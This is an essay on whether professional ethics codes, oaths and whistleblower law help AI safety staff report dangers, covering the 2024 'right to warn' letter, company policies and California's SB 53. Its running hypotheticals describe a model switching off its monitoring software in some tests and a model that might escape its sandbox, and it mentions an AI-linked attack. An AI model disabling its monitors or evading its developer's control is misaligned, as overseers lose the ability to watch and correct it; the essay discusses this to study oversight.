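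States have changed the wording, sometimes in ways that matter. North Carolina's transport department teaches engineers that the state's rule requires them to notify the employer, the client, the contractor, other affected parties and regulatory agencies (NCDOT, 2026). Colorado's rule, as published on the legal website Justia, has "and/or" where NSPE has "and", so an engineer there could apparently notify only her employer. California's rule, also on Justia, lets licensees disclose confidential information when they discover a hazard in their own field that may threaten the public. This would help an engineer answer a complaint to the board, but it might not defeat an employer's claim for breach of contract.

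These rules don't bind most engineers, because most have no licence. States generally require one to offer engineering services to the public, but many exempt people who work on their own employer's products. An engineer who designs brakes for a carmaker can usually spend her whole career without a licence, so a board has nothing to revoke. Most safety staff at AI companies have never even trained for a licence in any branch of engineering.

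### Does the duty fit an AI researcher's doubts?

Suppose a researcher runs a new model through 1,000 test tasks before its release. In four of them, the model switches off the software that monitors it, and she can't explain why. Her manager thinks four is few enough. She doubts it but isn't certain he's wrong. The company decides to release the model.

The NSPE duty depends on the engineer knowing of a hazard. The transit engineer knew of one because he had a failed test and could picture the crash. The AI researcher has a failure rate but no clear idea of what would follow. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day and the rate held, it would disable its monitor 4,000 times a day, possibly without hurting anybody. Much of the worry about advanced models looks more like her four cases, though some findings are much closer to a known hazard, such as good evidence that a model can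 help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

The IEEE and software engineering codes avoid this problem by covering possible dangers. But almost every frontier model might endanger the public in some way, so a researcher who took the wording literally would be reporting constantly, and the recipients would soon stop reading the reports.

The second assumption is that the field has an accepted standard of care, which AI safety mostly lacks. A structural engineer can show that a beam is too thin for its load under the building code, but nobody has agreed how many times in 1,000 a model may switch off its monitor. NSPE's specific duty to refuse applies to work that breaks engineering standards, so it would give the researcher very little basis for refusing.

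Her company's own safety policy might be the best substitute. If the policy sets a limit and the release would exceed it, she can point to a rule her managers wrote. Under ACM's confidentiality clause, which works like AAAI's, she could then take the evidence to an appropriate authority. But a company can rewrite its policy before a release. In a passage about systems that become part of society's infrastructure, ACM also gives computing professionals a duty to see that standards of care are developed where none exist. Such standards might help a researcher a few years from now.

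An AI safety researcher would achieve less by refusing to sign off than a structural engineer would, because an AI company can usually release a model without any particular researcher's signature.

The third assumption, that there is an authority to notify, is partly true. A city building department employs people who can read a structural plan, and it can halt construction. Some governments have AI institutes with good technical staff, and some have begun to name bodies to receive reports of AI dangers. But a researcher may struggle to find one that can both understand her four test cases and act on them before the release. The Medicare breach was a much easier case because it was obvious which agency to tell.

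She still has a duty to warn her employer despite these problems, because that duty doesn't depend on an outside authority or an agreed standard. Under the computing codes, a reasonable doubt is enough to trigger it. Under the software engineering code, she should also refuse if the company asks her to sign the evaluation that approves the model for release, because she doesn't have a well-founded belief that the model is safe.

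## Do codes of ethics change what engineers do?

Showing software developers a code of ethics seems to have little or no effect on their decisions. Oaths work slightly better, at least when people would gain only a few pence by breaking them. Codes probably work better when somebody enforces them, but hardly any of the evidence comes from engineers who had to defy an employer.

### An experiment with the ACM code

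*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes the most direct test. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. They told 78 participants that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards.

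Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and chose between two actions, or said they were unsure. Most came from dilemmas programmers had posted online, such as how much user data to collect. Two resembled recent scandals, including Volkswagen's software that cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an inspection.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. Excluding the two students who hadn't spent time on the code didn't change the result.

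This is decent evidence against the idea that developers behave badly because they haven't read the rules. But the study was too small to detect a modest effect. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 58 of the 78 people who saw the code (74%) chose the more popular answer, compared with 56 of the 90 who didn't (62%). That gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even with students and professionals combined, the groups were only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 points or more.

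The control group was also given a general statement that the company is ethical, so the comparison measures only what the code adds to that statement. Participants reported what they would do, with no manager pressuring them and no job to lose. McNamara and colleagues chose this method partly because the software engineering researchers they interviewed in a pilot were reluctant to discuss dilemmas they had faced. The design can't show whether a code helps an engineer who has already decided to object and wants something to cite.

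In a side result that may be more useful than the main one, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal would have built the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to build it. This wasn't a randomised comparison, and students who follow such news may be more careful anyway. Still, if people learn more from real cases than from principles, the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach might be better training for safety staff than AAAI's code.

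### Oaths

An oath requires more of people than a code does, because they have to make the promise themselves. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment on oaths, reported in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The 21,506 participants, in Britain and the United States, earned an average of 49 pence by sorting numbers. They then reported their income, and 35% of the amount they reported went to the Red Cross as a "tax", so anyone who under-reported kept more money. Before reporting, most participants saw one of 21 honesty oaths, and a control group saw none.

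People who saw an oath reported 86.2% of their income on average, compared with 82.3% in the control group. This 3.9-point gain is very small by the usual standard (d = 0.09, or 9% of a standard deviation). An experiment the size of the ACM one would almost certainly not have detected an effect this small.

The wording seemed to matter:

| Oath | Average income reported | People who under-reported |
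|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to report honestly the income from this task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, after a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Promise sworn on one's honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Promise made to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The best oath that Zickfeld and colleagues tested named the exact act in question, and it worked better when people had to retype it than when they ticked a box. Appeals to honour, trust, empathy and good character had no reliable effect. The ranking is uncertain because no elaborate oath clearly beat the plain promise after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The behavioural scientists, finance workers and laypeople they asked for predictions all failed to predict which oath would work best, so a committee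 drafting an oath may also misjudge which wording will work.

Other experiments have found mostly similar results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a similarly small effect across a series of studies (d = 0.13), though in one of them the oath made people less honest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering a truth-telling oath cut dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

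Much of Suskind's Hinton Oath, such as the promise to use one's skills to improve human life, is closer to the oaths that failed than to those that worked. An AI company could try something narrower. Just before a release decision, each evaluator could type out and sign a statement that she had reported every test in which the model crossed one of the company's limits. This would cost almost nothing. But the experiments tested whether people would give up a few pence to stay honest, and an evaluator with $1.25 million in unvested shares has far more to lose. She also has to speak up against a superior, which none of the oaths in the tax game required.

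### The Dutch bankers' oath

Dutch banking provides a test with real professionals. Since 2015 the Netherlands has required bank employees to swear, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre of their work. Employees are personally accountable for breaches, which an independent foundation handles.

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks for *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*. Each shopper wanted a car costing €8,000, had €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it, and asked about a loan. Dutch guidance suggests keeping about €3,800 in reserve, so the shopper could afford the car without borrowing, and a loan would mainly benefit the bank.

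In ordinary visits, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan. When the shopper began by asking what the bankers' oath was for, the figure fell to 29.9%. A more general question about how the bank protected its customers' interests had no such effect.

Every adviser had taken the oath to put the customer's interest first, but nearly half recommended the bank's product against that interest. Having taken the oath seems to have influenced advisers much less than hearing a customer mention it. *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (DutchNews, 2016) reported research finding that two thirds of the financial staff who took the oath did not feel bound by it.

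The drop of 16.4 points is much bigger than any effect in the tax game, but its cause is unclear. The question may have appealed to advisers' consciences, or it may have made the shopper look like someone who knew how to complain. The study had no group of advisers who had never sworn the oath, so it measures the effect of a reminder but not of the oath itself.

### What engineers say stops them

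Interviews suggest that many engineers already know what they ought to do. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They describe the common pattern as "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning engineers saw the harms and often wanted to act but couldn't. One participant thought colleagues' concerns were all valid but said, "I think none of them get raised."

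The study identifies five mechanisms:

- Responsibility fragmentation. Engineers who build one layer of a system are a long way from the people it affects.
- Compliance displacement. Tools and checklists take over from ethical judgement.
- Incentive misalignment. Leaders reward speed more than rigour.
- Financial displacement. Commercial pressure wears down people's ethical motivation over time.
- Institutional skill mismatch. Companies expect engineers to make ethical judgements without the training for them.

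A code could help a little by telling engineers that preventing harm is their responsibility too, and training could also help. Neither does much to change what leaders reward. Safety staff have an advantage over most engineers in training and responsibility because looking for harm is their job, but they face at least as much commercial pressure.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) lists the engineers' industries but not the number of interviews, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings. Interviews record how people explain their own inaction, and blaming the company is more comfortable than blaming oneself. The study had no comparison group of engineers who worked under an enforceable code, so it can't show that such a code would fail.

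An earlier study, *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), is less flattering. The 27 AI engineers interviewed often thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were beyond their power or ability to answer, or weren't their responsibility. Engineers who think safety is another team's job might change their minds after reading a code that makes safety part of their job, but those who lack power need an ally. People hired to work on AI ethics struggle too. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed ethics workers at technology companies and found a gap between the companies' policies and their practices.

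Some engineers speak up and suffer for it. In a 2023 BCS survey of 1,304 IT professionals, 19% (about 250 people) said they had faced an ethical challenge in the past year while deploying a high-stakes system. According to Tech Monitor, 41% of them had no support from their organisation in resolving it, and just over a third had only informal support, such as a chat with a manager. The survey also found that 13% had been threatened with discipline or dismissal for reporting concerns. That figure seems more likely to refer to those who had faced a challenge (about 32 people) than to all respondents (about 170). One IT manager said superiors "threatened my job if I did it again".

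BCS used the survey to argue that people in high-stakes AI jobs should be registered professionals. According to Futurescot, BCS also asked for safe whistleblowing channels. The survey supports this second request better, because registration would do little for the manager whose job was under threat unless it also put pressure on the employer.

### BART, Challenger and the Hyatt Regency

Three famous cases show what codes did for engineers under pressure, or failed to do.

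In the early 1970s, three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the new rail system around San Francisco, came to believe its automatic train control was unsafe. Their managers dismissed their concerns, so they went to a member of BART's board, who made the concerns public. BART fired all three engineers in March 1972. That October, a few weeks after the system opened, a fault in the control equipment sent a train off the end of the line at Fremont, injuring several people.

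The engineers sued. In 1975 IEEE filed a brief in support, arguing that an engineer's contract contains an implied promise that the employer won't fire her for protecting the public as her profession's ethics require. If the court had agreed, a voluntary code would have gained some legal force against employers. But the engineers settled before any ruling, for a reported total of $75,000. One weakness in their case was that they had at first denied to their managers that they were behind the complaint. NSPE's ethics board had already advised engineers to tell the company before going outside it. Following that advice might have left them with a stronger case, though BART might have fired them sooner.

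The code gave IEEE a reason to intervene and an argument to make, but it didn't save anybody's job, and IEEE acted nearly three years after the dismissals.

The Challenger engineers had less time. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching the next morning because they feared the boosters' rubber seals would fail in the cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to talk privately. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and Thiokol approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

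Thiokol's engineers had taken the first step in every code by warning their employer, and their client had heard the warning too. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, but another manager signed it instead.

However, a duty to go further might have helped. The presidential commission that investigated found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the engineers' objections. NSPE's rule requires an overruled engineer to also tell any other appropriate authority, and there was one higher up in NASA. But the engineers would have had to reach it overnight, bypassing their own bosses and the company's most important customer, and the codes gave them no channel for doing so and no protection if they did.

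A body with real power did act in the Hyatt Regency case. In July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods, so the upper walkway's beams would have carried only that walkway's weight. A change during construction replaced each long rod with two shorter ones and hung the lower walkway from the upper one. The connections under the upper beams then carried both walkways, about twice the load. The engineering firm approved the drawings without properly checking those connections.

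Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of the two responsible engineers in January 1986, after a finding of gross negligence. They couldn't shift the blame to the steel fabricator who had proposed the change, because an engineer who seals plans is responsible for them.

Four and a half years after the deaths in the Hyatt case, Missouri punished two engineers for careless work. Nobody had ordered them to approve a design they thought was dangerous. So although the case is often cited as proof that licensing works, it provides little evidence about whether the threat of losing a licence makes engineers stand up to a boss. The threat may well make them check drawings more carefully.

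### Does a code need power behind it?

This evidence has two plausible readings. The first is that codes do nothing by themselves, because pay, authority and the fear of punishment determine what people do. On this view, a code mostly describes what a profession would like to be true. The second is that a code works when a body with power enforces it, because engineers then know what the body will punish and have an excuse that an employer has to take seriously. On either reading, an unenforced code will achieve very little. The readings differ on whether the code's wording matters once somebody enforces it.

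Some oaths in the tax game worked even though nobody enforced them, which suggests that "nothing" is slightly too strong. According to the abstract of *Good apples in good barrels*, pooled results from earlier research suggest that strongly enforced codes reduce unethical behaviour, but only a limited number of studies support this. The Dutch result also leans towards the second reading, because advisers behaved differently when a customer mentioned the oath, even though the same foundation could discipline them in every branch.

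The second reading is probably closer to the truth, though the body's power has to reach the employer. A licensing board puts pressure on employers indirectly, because any replacement engineer could also lose their licence. IEEE had no such power over BART. Laws that protect or reward whistleblowers also put pressure on employers, and engineers can use them without a professional body.

A better study would vary the code and its enforcement separately. The simplest option is to repeat the ACM experiment with four groups. Half the participants would see a code, and some in each half would learn that a board could end their career for misconduct. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between any two groups would take roughly 400 people in each, and the experiment would still measure only intentions.

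Many American companies employ licensed and unlicensed engineers on similar products, so researchers could compare how often each group reports dangers. But people who choose to get a licence may be more careful to begin with. A better approach would be to compare how often engineers reported dangers before and after their state changed its rules on reporting to outside authorities.

The best opportunity to test this in AI is the British assurance code due by mid-2027. Researchers could borrow the Dutch method and hire practitioners to check a system with a planted flaw, for a client who asks them to leave the flaw out of their report. They could do this before the code comes out, after it does, and again after the register removes its first member. If honest reporting rises only after the first removal, enforcement matters. Researchers would need to plant a second flaw, one the code doesn't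 cover, to test whether the wording matters too. If practitioners become equally likely to report both flaws, they are responding to the register's power, and the code's text adds very little.

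## What did the 2024 "right to warn" letter achieve?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up some of their power over staff who warn about dangers. No professional body backed them. The letter made four requests. The leading companies have now granted most of the first and parts of the second and third, but none is known to have accepted the fourth. OpenAI made its biggest concession before the letter came out.

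### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. OpenAI was then pressing departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation (Vox article exposing the terms, quoted in Willison 2024). Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the ban covered even criticism based on public facts.

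OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work they had already done, not just the unvested shares that people normally lose by leaving.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. In May he wrote that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and press estimates put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report dangers at AI companies, describes his case in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017, and by one estimate more than 500 people may have signed. Those who signed couldn't mention the agreement, so outsiders learned its extent only when someone refused to sign.

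OpenAI backed down within a week of Vox's 17 May article. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he added, "This is on me". He also said he hadn't known about the provision, though Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. On 23 May OpenAI released most former employees from the ban, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It promised not to cancel vested shares whether or not people had signed, and this covered Kokotajlo.

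### The letter of 4 June

Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Ziegler, helped organise the letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, endorsed the letter.

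The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Governments could make companies disclose some of this information but not all of it, and the public could not make them disclose any. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves.

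The signatories argued that whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared weren't yet regulated. An evaluator who revealed that her manager had hidden a virus-related test result might therefore have no protection.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April. Google didn't respond to reporters.

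### An end to gag clauses

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements barring criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. OpenAI had conceded most of this in May. Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that it had been removing them since 1 June, three days before the letter, and would not enforce the old ones.

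The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on whether they have said publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety whistleblowing. According to AIWI, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero. A zero means that a company has made no such statement, whether or not it silences its staff in practice.

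This is the letter's clearest success, if one counts Kokotajlo's refusal as part of the same campaign. But it rests mostly on promises.

### An anonymous way to report

Under the letter's second principle, companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. No leading company is known to offer all of this.

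OpenAI comes fairly close. In October 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and the version it adopted in January 2026 is 13 pages long, up from three (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can report anonymously through a hotline, and the company says it can't see data that would identify them. They may also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. But hotline reports go to the compliance team, which decides whether to pass a concern on to the board's safety committee.

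OpenAI treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Its investigators try to establish what happened in misconduct cases. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which is not a formal investigation under the policy. For example, if a researcher reported that a model switched off its monitor in four of 1,000 tests, the company could close her case by confirming that senior managers knew about those four tests and chose to release the model anyway.

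AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The policy still has no appeals process, and its promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before raising serious concerns internally.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Anonymous reports go to the executive responsible for those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic has also committed to monitoring how well the system works, which AIWI says no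 other frontier company had done publicly.

As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies, or had published only fragments. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI campaigned for publication. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company. Google's parent company and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

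A published policy isn't necessarily a better one. These scores, out of 10, come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which predates both Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's rewrite:

| Company | Overall | Who is protected | Access to the policy | Guidance on reporting to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
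| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AIWI has tried to provide some of what the companies don't through Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help someone who isn't sure whether a result is alarming, though the expert would have to judge the result without seeing the data.

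### Criticism in public

The third principle was that companies should support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as staff protected trade secrets. Two resignations in autumn 2026 suggest that people who leave can now speak fairly freely.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, report that he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This is only one case, and Hubinger is senior, but he was a current employee criticising his company under his own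 name, which the third principle was meant to allow.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that the company's culture was broken and that releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If Robinson had left in early 2024, he would probably have had to choose between publishing the essay and keeping his shares.

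But both men resigned, and the letter was also meant to protect people who stay. OpenAI's policy encourages argument inside the company and protects reports to the authorities, but it contains no general promise to protect staff who criticise the company in public.

### Disclosure as a last resort

Under the fourth and most radical principle, companies would not retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process if the company had an adequate one, meaning one that reached the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Without such a process, employees would be free to go straight to the public.

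OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct. Its appendix for the European Union is closer to what the letter asked for. It explains that EU law may protect people who go public about breaches of EU law after a company or authority fails to act in time, or if the danger is imminent. The policy offers nothing comparable to staff in San Francisco.

Companies have a reasonable objection to the fourth principle. Each employee would decide for herself when the internal process had failed, and one who judged wrongly could publish information that helped competitors or made a model easier to misuse. The signatories answered that companies could avoid most such disclosures by building a process that employees trusted.

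### Three more departures and a disputed dismissal

Two cases at OpenAI have tested its ban on retaliation. In early January 2026, the month it published its revised policy, the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says she had also raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement carried by The Currency. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

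Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers will notice. A ban on retaliation doesn't help much when the employer gives another reason for its action, unless someone independent can examine that reason.

Around the start of October, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with two co-authors, gives both sides, though Koch founded AIWI and is hardly neutral. OpenAI said the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.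 Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

If Balesni is right, OpenAI punished him for contact with the kind of independent body that the signatories wanted employees to be able to approach, but if OpenAI is right, it enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule. Either way, its staff may conclude that they should be careful about talking to evaluators.

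### How much was the letter's doing?

Several of the changes have other plausible causes. OpenAI dropped its exit terms because of Kokotajlo and Vox, and its hotline was already running before the letter. OpenAI published its first policy after former employees had complained to the US financial regulator and five senators had written to Altman. Anthropic published its policy after AIWI's campaign and the passage of SB 53, a California law that protects some AI whistleblowers. AIWI itself says the direct effect of Kokotajlo's case on policy is unknown.

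The letter probably mattered most to lawmakers, because it described a legal gap that a statute could fill. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later supported one such bill, SB 53.

### A right to speak or a duty to speak?

The signatories asked that employees be allowed to warn people about dangers they see. Their principles don't require employees to do so, whereas the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires an engineer to give warning if someone overrules her on a danger to life.

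Like the letter, company policies mostly let employees raise safety concerns without requiring them to. In its first published policy, OpenAI (2024) told staff they had "a responsibility to speak up" about misconduct. In the 2026 version, OpenAI expects staff to report conduct that might break company policies, but only "asks" them to raise safety concerns that normal discussion hasn't resolved. It also expects managers to pass concerns on promptly, but the policy sets no penalty for an employee who stays silent.

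There are good reasons to prefer a right to a duty. Much of the evidence in AI safety is ambiguous, and a right lets the person closest to it decide whether to report it. A duty also exposes employees to blame. After an accident, investigators would look for whoever had seen a warning sign, and they would often find a junior researcher who had received a suspicious log file. Under a duty, the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 could have faced discipline for not pushing harder, although nobody yet understood what the board meant. Employees who expect to be blamed might run fewer tests or describe the results vaguely, so that nobody could later prove what they knew. And if the law doesn't protect people who report, employees with a duty to report could lose their jobs either for reporting or for staying silent.

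One argument for a duty to report is that people rarely use a freedom to speak when they would be penalized for it. Until Kokotajlo, apparently everyone who received OpenAI's exit agreement signed it. The letter's first principle would remove that particular penalty, but others are harder to remove. One employee who answered an anonymous survey for AIWI's *AI Companies* expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A duty helps such a person because she can tell her manager that she had no choice, and colleagues are less likely to see her as disloyal. It also makes silence more informative, because if staff must report breaches of a safety limit and none do, the board has some reason to think there weren't any.

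Fear of blame is a reason to write the duty narrowly. The duty could apply only to people who recognised a danger and said nothing, which would exempt the team that saw the message board. It could also follow ACM's code, which requires members to report risks to their superiors but leaves outside disclosure to their judgement. That limit would probably suit most of safety staff's doubtful findings.

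A duty to report internally would not have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the breach, so its members would have met that duty without Services Australia learning anything more. A duty to make sure the victim of a confirmed breach is told promptly would have covered this case. It would also be easier to obey than a general duty to report danger, because the employee would know what had happened and whom to tell.

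## When does the law protect AI employees who report dangers?

Most American whistleblower law protects private-sector employees only when they report lawbreaking, and a company can release a dangerous AI model without breaking any law. New York protects employees who warn of serious dangers more generally, and California protects some AI employees who report fears of a catastrophe. Bills in Congress would extend protection nationwide, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

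An example makes the laws easier to compare. Suppose an AI company is about to run a hacking test like the one OpenAI ran in July 2026, and one of its evaluators believes the model could get out of its sandbox. Her manager has heard her concerns and wants to go ahead. The model hasn't harmed anyone, and as far as she knows the company hasn't broken any law. She wants to tell someone in government.

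### Legal but dangerous

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has legislated sector by sector, covering nuclear energy in 1978 and federal employees in 1989, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Some of these laws cover dangers as well as crimes. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and railroad workers may report hazardous conditions.

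AI employees have no such federal law. Those at publicly traded companies may have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only if they report something like securities fraud (Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). A researcher might qualify if her company had lied to shareholders about a failed safety test. The evaluator in the example wouldn't, because nobody has lied to investors.

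In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a harder case, in which a company finds that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but an employee who confidentially told the government beforehand could probably be fired without any legal remedy.

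Bullock and Arnold think lawmakers can close this gap without exposing trade secrets by protecting only employees who report serious dangers to the government or within their company.

### What California's SB 53 covers

California was the first state to pass a whistleblower law specifically for frontier AI. The governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its strongest protections are for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee.

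A covered employee may report that her company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
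- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The evaluator's fear fits the last two items well, but the harm she fears may not be large enough. An incident that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall below both thresholds. Nobody is known to have died in the Hugging Face attack, and its cost was presumably far below $1 billion, so the evaluator probably wouldn't have met the test even if she had predicted exactly that attack. She could argue that a model able to escape might attack a hospital network next time, but her company would reply that she was speculating.

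Her second option may be more useful. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report violations of the act itself, however small the danger. The act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If her company promised in its framework to isolate dangerous tests from the internet and the planned test is not isolated, she can report a violation of the law. This gives a company's own policy some of the force of an engineering standard, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The company can still rewrite its policy, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

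SB 53 protects an employee's reports only to California's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's managers, and other covered employees with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or a company that the model might attack. So it probably wouldn't have protected the conversations with outside safety organisations that OpenAI allegedly held against Balesni, even if those conversations had concerned a catastrophic risk.

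Under SB 53, companies report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts reports from the public. But the act doesn't list that office among the bodies to which an employee may safely report. The state's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who told the office about a violation, though probably not one who told it only about a danger.

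### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

This gives employees part of what the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted. The directors must eventually see reports that the law covers, even if a compliance team would not have passed them on. But the reports could reach them too late. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came within days of OpenAI's decision to resume testing.

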